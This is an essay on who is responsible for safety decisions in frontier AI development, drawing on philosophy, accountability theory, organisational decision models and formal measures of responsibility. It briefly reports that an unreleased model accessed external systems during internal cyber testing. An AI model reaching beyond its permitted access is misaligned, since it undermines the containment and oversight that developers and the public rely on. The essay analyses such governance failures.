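# Who Is Responsible for Safety Decisions in AI Development, and How It Can Be Established

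## What counts as a safety decision, and what it means to be responsible for one

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend months building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. During that time, their staff make many choices that raise or lower the chance that the finished system will hurt someone. Each of these is a safety-relevant decision, and so is a choice to leave things as they are. Philosophers, lawyers, safety engineers and scholars of public administration have all written about who is responsible for such decisions, but they do not always mean the same thing by "responsible".

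Suppose a company releases a language model, a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's computer network, and the hospital has to cancel surgeries. Who decided that the model was safe enough to release?

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. The executive who approved the release is the obvious person to hold responsible, but the paper also calls for companies to record the earlier decisions that made it inevitable, such as which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. "Inevitable" may be too strong, since the executive can still refuse, but by then other people have shaped the model and chosen what evidence to collect about it.

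### From data to incident response

Job titles differ between companies, and developers publish less about the early stages of development than about release, so identifying who makes the early decisions takes some inference.

Development starts with data and with compute, the processing power that training uses. Executives approve the budget. A data team then chooses what the model will learn from, and its decision whether to leave out working malicious code bears directly on the hospital. These decisions leave behind a budget approval and, if the team is careful, a dataset record that gives the origin of each source.

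During pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, the research lead has to decide whether to test partly trained versions or wait until the end. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' policies typically call for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. Someone still has to decide how often to run them, and the training plan and the log of the run record that decision.

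The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the better-rated behaviour more likely. The tasks run in computer environments built for the purpose, called training environments. An engineering team decides which environments to admit and how much of the outside network each can reach. These choices are usually recorded only in configuration files and review notes, but some reach the company's leadership. For example, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

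An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For the hospital, the relevant test is whether the model can carry out an intrusion. The evaluation team decides how thoroughly to test this, including how many attempts to make, which tools to provide, and whether to turn off the model's refusals. A weak test can make the model look safer than it is. The team then writes a report, but the people who make the next decision may read only a summary of it.

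Those people compare the results with a risk threshold, a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which extra obligations begin. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with High capability until the associated risks are sufficiently small. For a model with Critical capability, it must also have adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Test results do not always show which threshold a model has reached. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a short item for Bloomberg, that the company was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk. That assumption was a decision, as the opposite one would have been, and either belongs in a written capability assessment.

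A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as a filter on dangerous requests or a limit on who gets access. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient and may recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protection. The company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A safety case may support this decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because an argument that holds for a chatbot may fail for the same model with access to a command line.

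Before any customer sees the model, the company's own staff may use it to write code or run experiments, which is called internal deployment. Research and security managers decide which employees and automated agents get access, and with what permissions, and the only record of these decisions may be an access request. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to match the company's practices to Californian and European law, covers models deployed externally and only "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from circumventing oversight.

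Executives decide when to release a model, to whom and with which protections. They leave an internal approval and usually a system card, a public report on the model's tests and safeguards. Monitoring staff then watch for misuse. If the criminal's requests set off an alert on a Friday evening, an analyst decides whether to pass it on, and her note on a ticket may be the only record. Once harm is under way, a response lead and senior managers decide whether to block accounts, restrict the model or withdraw it, and whom to tell. This stage, incident response, is usually documented in a timeline and, later, a post-mortem, which explains what happened and why. OpenAI (2026) lists incident response among the areas that its governance framework covers.

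### When nobody acts

Some of the decisions that matter most to the hospital are decisions to do nothing, such as when the research lead sees a worrying intermediate result and lets the run continue, or when the analyst closes the alert. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) is a framework by philosophers, lawyers and engineers at the University of York. It holds that a person or an institution can be responsible for omissions as well as for decisions and actions.

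It is harder to say whose omission it was. *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (Gardner, 2008) discusses a man who falls against a bystander after someone hits him. We can ask him to justify or excuse himself only if he could have done something that would have spared the bystander. That test alone covers too many people in a large company, where hundreds of employees could have done something that would have spared the hospital. It becomes usable if we also ask whose job it was to stop the run or pass the alert upwards. If it was nobody's job, the institution's failure to assign it is itself an omission. Where it is unclear which individuals were involved, Porter and colleagues recommend first attributing the decision or omission to the institution.

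### Four senses of "responsible"

In 1968 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show how many meanings the word "responsibility" has. *Responsibility*, an encyclopedia entry by Johnson, reprints the story. As captain, the man is responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. This is role responsibility, the duties that come with a position. He gets drunk every night and is responsible for the loss of the ship, which is causal responsibility. Criminal and civil courts hold him responsible, which is legal liability. He is also morally responsible for the deaths. He maintains that the winter storms were responsible, which may be partly true as a claim about causes, but it does not answer the claims about his role, his legal liability or his moral responsibility.

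Hart's own list included capacity, the psychological ability to understand and control one's actions (the doctors in the story judge the captain sane). Porter and colleagues assume that the people concerned have capacity, and work with causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. Their scheme is useful because they attach conditions to each of these four kinds.

For causation they suggest the NESS test, which defines a cause as a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set. Suppose a capable model, a missing filter, a determined criminal and an unpatched hospital server were together enough to produce a harm. Any one of these was a cause if the others would not have been enough without it. It need not be the only cause or the main one. Many people at the company will pass this test, which is one source of what philosophers call the problem of many hands.

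To be morally responsible for an outcome, a person must have been a cause of it, must have had a practical choice not to be, and must have been able to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, she must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. An evaluation engineer who ran the tests she was given, in the week she was allowed, is probably a cause of the hospital's trouble. Whether she is to blame depends on what she could have known and whether she could have refused.

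Legal liability has its own conditions. In common-law countries, the company is liable for negligence only if it owed the hospital a duty of care and breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm falls within the scope of the duty. But an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without having contributed to it, so Porter and colleagues oversimplify when they treat causation as necessary for liability in general. Several of the same researchers acknowledge this kind of employer liability elsewhere.

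A role is reasonably assigned if it is clear, suited to the context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Porter and colleagues give the example of an engineer told to deliver on time when doing so conflicts with her duty to make the product acceptably safe. In their scheme, an AI system can have tasks and can be a cause. But it has no legal duties or liability, because no legal system recognises it as a person, and no moral duties or blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Talk of handing moral responsibility to the system is therefore a warning sign.

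### The York role model

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) turns these senses into a method. Its basic statement is "Actor is responsible for Occurrence", where the actor is a person, an institution or an AI-based system and the occurrence is a decision, action or omission. A team of experts draws a diagram of the actors, their tasks and the resources that pass between them (a dataset, a warning, a prediction). They label each link to show who is responsible for what and in which sense, who uses what, or who is subordinate to whom. The team then uses a list of prompts to check whether each task is missing, late, incorrect or only partly done, and whether it is assigned to the wrong actor, to two actors at once, or to one who already has too much to do.

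The researchers tried the method on a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) struck and killed a pedestrian while driving itself. They compared the findings, most of which came from the official accident investigation, with causes and legal outcomes.

| Finding | Actor | Causal contribution | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive driver | Safety driver | Yes | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
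| Little monitoring of the driver's attention | Uber ATG | Yes | Not tested |
| Poor risk analysis of experimental systems | Uber ATG | Yes | Not tested |
| Automated braking switched off | Uber ATG | Yes | Not tested |
| Weak safety culture | Uber ATG | Yes | Not tested |
| Little state or federal oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | Yes | None |
| Pedestrian's behaviour | Pedestrian | Yes | None |
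| Emergency response | Emergency services | None | None |

Seven of the eight findings are causes, but only one person is criminally liable. Anyone who assigns responsibility from the court record alone will miss most of what went wrong.

An investigator using this method can find a task that nobody did properly, but cannot identify the person responsible if the evidence names only the company, which is a limit that matters for AI developers. Uber ATG appears in the model as a single actor because the public material does not name the individuals. Ryan and colleagues hold Uber ATG morally responsible for its poor safety culture but only causally responsible for the poor risk analysis, which they think was possibly not voluntary, given the pressure to deliver and fears for the organisation's survival. That seems lenient, because if such commercial pressure removes moral responsibility, there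 will be little left to attribute to anyone in a competitive industry. The researchers concede that such judgements may be highly subjective and leave firmer criteria to later work.

### Having to explain, and having something to lose

A person can be responsible for a decision without anyone being able to make them account for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European Union institutions, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a parliament or a court. The actor has to explain and justify her conduct, the forum can question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences. Answerability is the part of accountability that covers explaining and being questioned.

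Some scholars think that explanation and debate are enough for accountability. Bovens disagrees, because without the possibility of consequences the actor is merely passing on information. For him, consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal, such as a ruined reputation. A system card on a company's website is not enough, because it is addressed to the public at large, and nobody is holding the company to account unless a particular forum can demand further answers. An internal safety group that can question a research lead makes her answerable, but whether there is accountability depends on what can happen afterwards to her, or to the leaders who overrule the group. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the same reasoning to written records of decisions, calling the name on a record "decoration" if the record can change nothing.

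Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" differently, to mean deserving blame. Bovens's sense is easier for an outsider to check, because they can find out whether a forum exists and what powers it has without first deciding who was at fault.

Accountability in his sense concerns past conduct, as do blame and legal liability. Role responsibility mostly concerns future conduct. A head of security who joins the company the day after the hospital attack did not cause it and deserves no blame, but she is now responsible for closing the gap. Ryan and colleagues also applied their model to future responsibilities, using an AI system that predicts complications in diabetes patients. They found that someone needed to be responsible for checking the software tools used to build the system. They also found that many of the proposed remedies fell to the clinician, who might then bear more risk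 than before.

Looking for someone to blame can make it harder to find causes. Porter and colleagues mention NHS England guidance that advises investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it strongly with blame. Porter and colleagues consider this worry overstated, since causing a harm is only one of the conditions for being to blame for it. Gardner, following the philosopher J. R. Lucas, thinks that Hart put too much weight on blame. In ordinary life we often want to know who is responsible so that we can ask that person why she did it.

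### What could settle the question

Different senses of responsibility require different evidence. Company rules and job descriptions can show who had the role of deciding, but not who actually decided. Training logs and access records help establish what happened and when. An investigator needs dated decision records, minutes or messages to connect a choice to a person and to what she knew at the time. Interviews can add her reasons, though hindsight and self-interest may partly shape her account. Courts can compel a company to produce documents it would rather keep private, and outside auditors can compare its account with its practice. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), an early report on how to check developers' claims, recommended audit trails, which preserve critical information about how a system was built and deployed, partly so that a regulator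 could trace the steps that led to an accident. Omissions are the hardest to trace, because someone who never considered a question will seldom have written anything about it. The best evidence may be a rule that made it her job to consider it.

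## Why a decision often has no single moment and no single maker

Researchers who study organisations have doubted for decades that there is always a decision to find, though an investigator who asks who decided something usually assumes there is. An executive at General Motors once admitted, "I frequently don't know when a decision is made in General Motors." The executive could not remember a committee meeting that came to a vote. Usually someone summed up the developing position, and the others nodded or stated their terms.

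*Opening up Decision Making* (Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues, 1995) quotes this remark alongside a story that once circulated in Europe about another car maker. Its top managers had hired consultants to find out who in the company had "decided" to introduce a major new model. Possibly nobody had. Someone may have made a clay model of a speculative design, someone else may have seen what it meant for the engineering, and the new car may have resulted from thousands of later small choices about things like bumpers, assembly lines and advertising.

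In *Does Decision Get in the Way?*, Mintzberg and Waters (1990) called "decision" a construct, a category that observers use to make sense of what people in an organisation do. Langley and colleagues later took up the idea, defining a decision as a commitment to action. They consider the concept useful but sometimes misleading, because it leads researchers to look for a single moment of choice behind every action.

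The minutes of a meeting can be accurate and still be a poor guide to when a company became committed, and to what. Suppose a company announces that it will build a factory, and a researcher finds the minutes of the board meeting that approved it. The owner may have made up her mind six months earlier, when she visited the site. It may also be unclear what she committed herself to, since the approval could be a minor decision about where to build or a major bet on a growing market.

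Researchers have tended to find decisions because they start with something an organisation did, such as buying a computer, assume that somebody must have decided to do it, and work backwards. The people they interview may reinforce this assumption by remembering events as more logical and orderly than they were. Anyone who investigates the release of an AI model will be tempted to do the same, since the release is visible and the signed approval is easy to find.

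People can still be responsible for a decision that has no single moment or maker. At General Motors, somebody summed up the position that was forming, and the people who nodded could have objected. An investigator can ask each of them about their part, even if the decision can't be traced to a single date.

### Choices that leave the problem unsolved

Even when a decision has a date, it may not have settled the question people think it settled. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) tries to explain how this happens. It draws mainly on studies of universities, which it calls organised anarchies. Members of such organisations have inconsistent goals, do not understand the organisation's processes well, and drift in and out of its decisions.

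Four things then arrive more or less independently: problems, solutions, people with some time to give, and occasions that call for a decision, such as a contract to sign or a post to fill. Each occasion is a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. A solution may well come before its problem, as in the paper's example of a computer for which people have yet to find a use.

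Cohen and colleagues turned this into a computer simulation with ten choices, twenty problems and ten decision makers. Each problem attached to a choice adds to the energy people must spend before they can make that choice. In every period, each person and each problem moves to the available choice that seems closest to completion. The researchers ran the simulation for twenty periods in each of 324 situations, which differed in workload, who could take part in each choice, which problems people could raise there, how much energy each person had, and the order in which everything arrived.

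The simulated organisations made choices in three ways. In resolution, people work on the problems attached to a choice until they solve them. In oversight, they make the choice quickly while the relevant problems are attached to other choices. In flight, the problems move to another choice, and people can then make the original choice without solving them. A release review would end in flight if the reviewers could not agree whether a model can break into computer networks, moved the question to next month's review of monitoring, and then approved the release.

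On average, one of the ten choices remained unmade at the end, but 12.3 of the twenty problems remained unsolved. About 40 per cent of choices resolved a problem, and the share was lower when the workload was moderate or heavy. In the simulated hierarchies, important choices were less likely to resolve problems than unimportant ones. Among choices that arrived early, the organisations made 86 per cent of the important ones by flight or oversight, compared with 54 per cent of the unimportant ones.

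These numbers come from a simulation, and some of them may follow from how the researchers built it. A choice counts as "important" because of its place in the hierarchy, which means that fewer people can take part in it or fewer problems can reach it. So it is not very surprising that such choices often go through with their problems unsolved. Still, they are uncomfortably similar to choices made in a small executive meeting that junior staff cannot attend and have no way to send their concerns to.

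Langley and colleagues complain more broadly that researchers can use the garbage can model as a catch-all for anything they fail to explain. They cite Pinfield, who found that hierarchy and specialisation determine who takes part in a decision much more than the model allows. Pinfield's criticism applies to AI developers, which employ some people specifically to evaluate AI models and others to approve releases. But the garbage can model fits these companies in other ways, because their staff disagree about how much speed is worth and do not fully understand how training produces a given ability. Cohen and colleagues claim only that it describes part of what almost any organisation does.

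### How commitments build up

Langley and colleagues suggest that people often converge gradually on an image of the final action, with no distinct moment of choice. The process rarely reverses, partly because people would lose money, time or standing by turning back. A step that makes later steps more likely for this reason is a staged commitment. The model that a criminal later used against the hospital might have gone through several such commitments.

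The company first spends money on training. It can't recover that money, so from then on it makes sense to weigh the value of the finished model only against the remaining cost of finishing it. Then the chief executive tells investors that the model will be out in the autumn, and a delay that would have gone unnoticed before the announcement now needs a public explanation.

Contracts can also add pressure to release a model. A customer may have paid for early access, and the company owes its suppliers for computing power whether or not it has anything to sell. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to 517 billion dollars in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them with multiyear commitments. Such agreements do not set the release date of any particular model, but a company needs models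 to sell in order to pay for them.

Meanwhile, other teams start to depend on the model. The product team has built an application around it, and the sales team has trained its staff to demonstrate it. Their managers will reasonably argue against a delay because it would waste their teams' work.

A company can commit itself to a decision through its documents without anyone intending it. Suppose an evaluation engineer makes ten attempts to get a model to break into a test network. All ten fail, and she writes that she has found no sign of serious intrusion ability so far, but that she had little time and the model is still training. Her manager summarizes this as "low cyber risk in preliminary testing". The safeguards team then plans its filters for a low-risk model, and the release memo states that the safeguards are adequate for the assessed level of risk.

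Each author has reported the previous document fairly, but the engineer's doubts have disappeared. Her provisional judgement has become a premise of the safeguards plan, which has become a premise of the release. If the judgement is wrong, correcting it means redoing the work based on it. An investigator trying to establish who decided that the model was low-risk will find four documents, and perhaps nobody who remembers making that decision.

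### A project worth refusing and worth finishing

Careful people can end up completing a project that they would all have refused at the start. For example, a project might cost 100, in five stages of 20, and be worth 70 if finished and nothing otherwise. Anyone who considers the whole project will refuse it, because it loses 30.

| Stages finished | Already spent | Cost to finish | Gain or loss from finishing |
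|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | −30 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | −10 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | +10 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | +30 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | +50 |

After two stages the company has spent 40 and cannot recover it. Spending another 60 will bring in 70, so continuing pays. The company loses 30 overall if it finishes and 40 if it stops now. In general, a project that costs C and yields Y becomes worth finishing once the company has spent more than C − Y, which here is 30.

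The manager who approves the third stage ignores the 40 already spent and looks only at future costs and benefits, as textbooks recommend. She is not committing the sunk cost fallacy of treating past spending as itself a reason to continue. Experiments on escalation suggest that many people do commit it, which makes the problem worse.

The first two stages caused the damage. Perhaps someone approved each as a modest expense of 20 without asking about the other stages. Or perhaps everyone expected a yield of 110 and learned only after the second stage that it would be 70, in which case nobody reasoned badly at any point.

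The result depends on how much the company can recover. If it could sell the half-finished work for 15 after two stages, it would do better to stop than to continue and gain only 10. A safety team therefore has a reason to care whether a decision can be reversed long before it knows whether anyone will want to reverse it.

### The same arithmetic with delays

In the safety version, suppose the training environments have a flaw that makes the model more willing to attack other computers. Unless the company pauses to fix it, the flaw adds 6 units of expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability) at each of five stages. A pause would be as bad as 10 units of expected harm. The manager of each stage compares the pause only with the harm from her own stage and carries on, because 10 is more than 6. The expected harm adds up to 30 units, although a single pause at the start would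 have prevented all of it.

Suppose also that a later pause prevents only the harm from the remaining stages. It would prevent 24 before the second stage, 18 before the third and 12 before the fourth, so pausing would still have been justified each time. Before the fifth it would prevent only 6, so the last manager is right not to pause. She is the only one of the five who would have made the same decision after considering the whole remaining project. If the fifth stage is the release, she is also the one named on the approval.

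A staged commitment can bring this point forward. If a public launch date raises the cost of a pause from 10 to 20 after the second stage, a pause is no longer worthwhile, because it would prevent only 18 in harm. The company bears the cost of the delay, while the hospital and its patients bear much of the harm, so a manager who thinks only of the company will count less than 6 in harm for each stage.

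One remedy is to set the stopping point before the pressure begins. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading at a level fixed in advance so that nobody has to decide in a panic. A developer could write down, before training starts, which test results would end the project. This would help only if the people who wrote the rule could not quietly relax it later, when following it became expensive.

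### Contested questions that developers settle early

At an AI company, the choices that narrow a later release decision may look like routine engineering. If an engineering team trains a model on hundreds of tasks that reward breaking into computers, the model may be good at it by the time executives meet to decide on its release. The executives can still add filters or limit access, but training a different model would take months, and probably nobody will propose it.

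Evaluations affect what the executives can discuss. If the evaluation team never tested the model with command-line access, the release memo will have no results for that case, and a sceptic in the meeting will have only a suspicion to offer against the memo's figures.

Severity labels determine which events the executives hear about. Suppose an engineer sees the model contact a computer outside its test network and labels the incident "minor". The company's procedure sends only serious incidents to the safety group, so the memo truthfully reports that there were no serious incidents during training. The engineer's label settled whether the release meeting would discuss containment, though she thought she was only filling in a form.

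*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) provides a way to look for such moments. It uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's term "hard choice" for a choice between options that matter about equally but differ so much in kind that none is better than the others. More data or better mathematics will not settle such a choice. The people concerned have to deliberate about it, and developers who do not notice that the question is open will answer it by default while building the system.

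Their framework identifies no clear start to AI development, which is another reason the first decision is hard to date. It identifies four kinds of work in which hard choices arise, including specification, in which developers decide what the system is for and who has a say in it. A team that sets out to build a model that "solves more security tasks" has already taken a position on whether the world needs a model skilled at intrusion.

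Another is featurization, the choice of what the system will represent about its surroundings. Here Dobbe and colleagues ask which forms of dissent a technical choice will rule out. The records of a training environment can rule out dissent in a similar way. If the builder logs whether the model completed a task but not which other computers it tried to reach, anyone who later wants to object to those attempts will have no data on them.

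In optimization, developers adjust the system against chosen criteria, and they have to balance meeting the specification with making the system behave safely among real people and other systems. A company a week from launch may treat success in the laboratory as proof of both. Integration, the fourth kind of work, concerns the people the system affects once it is in use. Dobbe and colleagues ask whether those people can withdraw ("exit") or make their objections count ("voice"). The hospital in the example could do neither, because it was never a customer.

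Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give affected people a channel for dissent at each of these points. They also want the option of not building the system to remain open if people still disagree after discussion. Refusing the project in the table saves 30 before the first stage, but by the fourth stage it loses 50, and the people who suggest it will seem unreasonable.

The framework is a conceptual argument, concerned mainly with safety-critical systems and public infrastructure, and it does not measure how often developers overlook a contested question. It helps an investigator decide where to look, but she would still need the project's own documents to show whether anyone recognised the question.

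### When the release meeting is a real decision

A manager could fairly object that this overstates the ambiguity. Before a company releases a model, people meet, review the evidence and say yes or no, and the minutes record their names. Langley and colleagues accept that some organisations work like this. In a machine-like bureaucracy, administrators are supposed to decide formally and get their superiors' authorisation before anyone acts on the decision. AI developers with written release procedures have adopted at least the form of this kind of bureaucracy.

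Rocket launches show that a decision can have a clear moment, with everyone knowing who said what. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how each station answers in turn before the launch, and one "no-go" holds the rocket. But such a procedure is not enough by itself, since NASA also held formal reviews before it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

How much the meeting matters depends largely on whether it could have ended differently. After four stages of the project in the table, finishing costs only 20, so a sensible executive will refuse only if she learns that the expected yield has fallen below 20. She still makes a real decision at the meeting, but it is about whether such disastrous news has arrived, and no longer about whether the project was a good idea.

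An investigator can look for signs that refusal was possible, such as earlier meetings that delayed a release or attached conditions to it. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". OpenAI's pause of its largest planned reinforcement learning run suggests that leaders can hold back expensive work, at least after an alarming incident.

The objection is strongest when most of the harm would begin at release. The example with delays spread the harm evenly over five stages, but if 26 of the 30 units came from the last one, a pause before release would be well worth 10, whatever had happened earlier. Harm could plausibly be concentrated this way if a model is harmless inside the company but dangerous in the hands of criminals. This is especially plausible if the company plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work,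 because it cannot recall them once other people have copied them. The objection is weaker for a model that can do damage during training or internal deployment, because the harm may come before anyone meets to decide on release.

The people in the meeting also need the evidence. If the engineer's doubts about her ten attempts never reached them, they made a real decision, but about a model that was less safe than it looked on paper. They are answerable for approving it and for whether they asked how good the tests were. The people who removed the doubts are also answerable for doing so.

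Finally, the person who approves the release may have limited her own options earlier. A chief executive who announced the launch date, signed the compute contracts and set the testing budget cannot excuse approving the release by saying it was too late to refuse.

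## How philosophers and formal models divide responsibility among many people

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson rejected two answers to this problem because he thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. The hierarchical answer is to hold the person at the top responsible, and heads of organisations often follow it when they announce after a disaster that they take full responsibility. The collective answer is to hold everyone responsible together, or the organisation itself.

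Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, complains that political leaders who "take responsibility" usually suffer few consequences, and that people often then stop looking for anyone else who was responsible. The first complaint is weaker in business, because the chief executive of an AI company might lose her job, but the second still applies. If she apologises to the hospital and resigns, people may never ask why the analyst closed the alert.

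He doesn't object to fining an organisation, but he thinks individuals should be held responsible too. If the company alone is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, and the engineer who wrote down her doubts is treated the same as the manager who left them out. Individual members will also suffer many of the consequences of a penalty, and individual officials will have to carry out any reforms.

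He himself favours holding individuals responsible, on conditions much like those in the York framework. The person must have been a cause of the outcome and must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. But in a large organisation, almost everyone has an excuse that seems to show they don't meet these conditions.

### Excuses that organisations make easy

Suppose the analyst says that a colleague on the same shift would have closed the alert if she had not. This may well be true, because organisations make people replaceable. But the colleague could say the same about the next analyst. Thompson (2017) points out in *Designing Responsibility* that if the excuse is valid for one person, it is valid for each of them, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if, with no other sufficient act present, the outcome would not have happened without it.

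That makes many people causes, but Thompson doesn't claim they are all equally important. To single out one person, we have to consider what we expected of that person. An oil company executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, but if he neglected his duty, we can still cite his failure as one of the most important causes.

Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen the exact mistake, as long as she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. For example, a chief executive who announces an autumn launch can be expected to know that a deadline tempts people to leave out warnings, even if she couldn't have predicted that a particular manager would shorten an engineer's caveats to "low cyber risk in preliminary testing".

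Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean they did not choose the options in front of them. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain is still responsible for what he does, but we have to judge him against the alternatives he had. This seems a better approach to commercial pressure than the York researchers' lenient view of Uber ATG. A research lead who could not have cancelled a training run could perhaps have asked for another week of tests.

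Describing the outcome narrowly also makes it easier to identify who is responsible. Nobody at the company may be responsible for "the cancelled surgeries", but someone was responsible for testing the model's intrusion ability only ten times.

By contrast, the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson quotes the sentences that resulted, such as "information was not shared", which don't identify who failed to share it. He objects mainly on practical grounds. Even if every individual deserves to be excused, nobody can redesign a position without knowing what the person who held it did and what else she could have done.

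He admits that this approach has limits. Even after an investigator has found everyone who made a mistake and blamed each of them as much as is fair, the harm may still seem far greater than their combined faults.

### Blaming the computer

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. Another is bugs, which developers can dismiss as unavoidable. A third is people's use of the computer as a scapegoat, as if it were a moral actor. The fourth is ownership without liability, where a company keeps the rights to its software but denies responsibility for what the software does. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, revisit all four barriers for machine learning.

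A developer could use all four against the hospital by saying that hundreds of people worked on the model, that every model has flaws, that the model "decided" to help the criminal, and that the terms of use exclude liability. Only the first is about dividing responsibility between people, while the other three are ways for all of those people to avoid it at once.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a more respectable version of the scapegoat argument in 2004. He argued that machines that learn from experience create a "responsibility gap", because it is unfair to hold their makers responsible for behavior they cannot predict, and the machines cannot be responsible either. Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, replied in 2021 that no such gap exists, because people have more ways of holding one another responsible than the argument allows for.

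Thompson's treatment of ignorance supports the reply in most cases. An engineer who rewards a model for breaking into hundreds of practice computers can know to guard against an attack on a real one, even though she cannot know which one it may attack. Releasing a system that nobody can fully predict is also a human decision, and the people who made it knew the system was unpredictable.

Matthias's argument still has some force when even the kind of harm was unforeseeable, but each incident that becomes public makes that harder to claim. Now that OpenAI has disclosed that an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing, no other developer can plausibly say it could not have foreseen such an event.

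### A score for each reviewer

Philosophers can say that one person is more responsible than another without saying by how much. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern tried to quantify the difference. They were dissatisfied with theories that treat causation as all-or-nothing. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, each of her voters is a cause of the victory, but each seems less responsible for it than if she had won 6–5.

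To find a person's degree of responsibility, start with what actually happened and ask whether the outcome would have been different if she alone had acted differently. If so, her act was decisive and she scores 1. If not, imagine changing other facts, as few as possible, until her act becomes decisive. If the smallest number of changes is k, her degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1).

Someone who was not a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before a given voter's switch could change the result, so each voter scores 1/6.

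Suppose five reviewers at an AI company vote on a release and all approve. If any one of them could have blocked it, each was decisive and scores 1. If three approvals were enough, two others would have to refuse before any one reviewer's vote mattered, so each scores 1/3. In general, when n reviewers approve and the rule requires q approvals, k is n − q.

| Approvals required | Other votes that must change (k) | Score of each of the five |
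|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/5 |

Under the NESS test from the York framework, all five reviewers count as causes in every row, because each belongs to some group of approvals just large enough to approve the release. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, changing the approval rule can also change how responsible each reviewer is, even if they all read the same evidence and cast the same votes.

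These scores are not shares of a fixed total. They add up to 5 under the veto rule and 5/3 under the three-vote rule. Five people therefore need not each carry a fifth of the responsibility, and adding a sixth does not necessarily reduce everyone else's. Thompson (2004) also says in *The Problem of Many Hands* that one official can be more responsible than another without their degrees of fault corresponding to shares of compensation.

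Engineers can use the same score to measure fault tolerance. Chockler and Halpern advise making a system robust by ensuring that no component has a high degree of responsibility for the outcome. A company that wants its reviewers to be able to stop a dangerous release has to reverse this advice, because a score of 1/3 means that the approval would have survived any two reviewers changing their minds. A worried reviewer can do the least to stop a release under the approval rule that gives each reviewer the lowest score.

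The score depends on how the investigator models the case. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it, though Billy's would have done so a moment later. A crude model includes only who threw, so both count as causes and each scores 1/2. A better model also includes whose stone hit the bottle. Billy then scores 0, while Suzy scores either 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the investigator allows a case in which Billy throws perfectly and still misses.

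In a different case, two managers each sign a form giving the model access to the internet, one an hour before the other. If the first signature opens the connection, the second manager is not a cause of anything that follows. An investigator who has both forms but not the signing times will give the two managers equal scores.

### Blame as expected responsibility

A reviewer doesn't usually know how her colleagues will vote, and it seems odd to blame her more because the vote turned out to be close. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately from responsibility. A person's degree of blame is the average of her degrees of responsibility in the situations she thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each one was.

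They illustrate this with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but if each thinks there is a one in ten chance that he has the live bullets, each has degree of blame 1/10.

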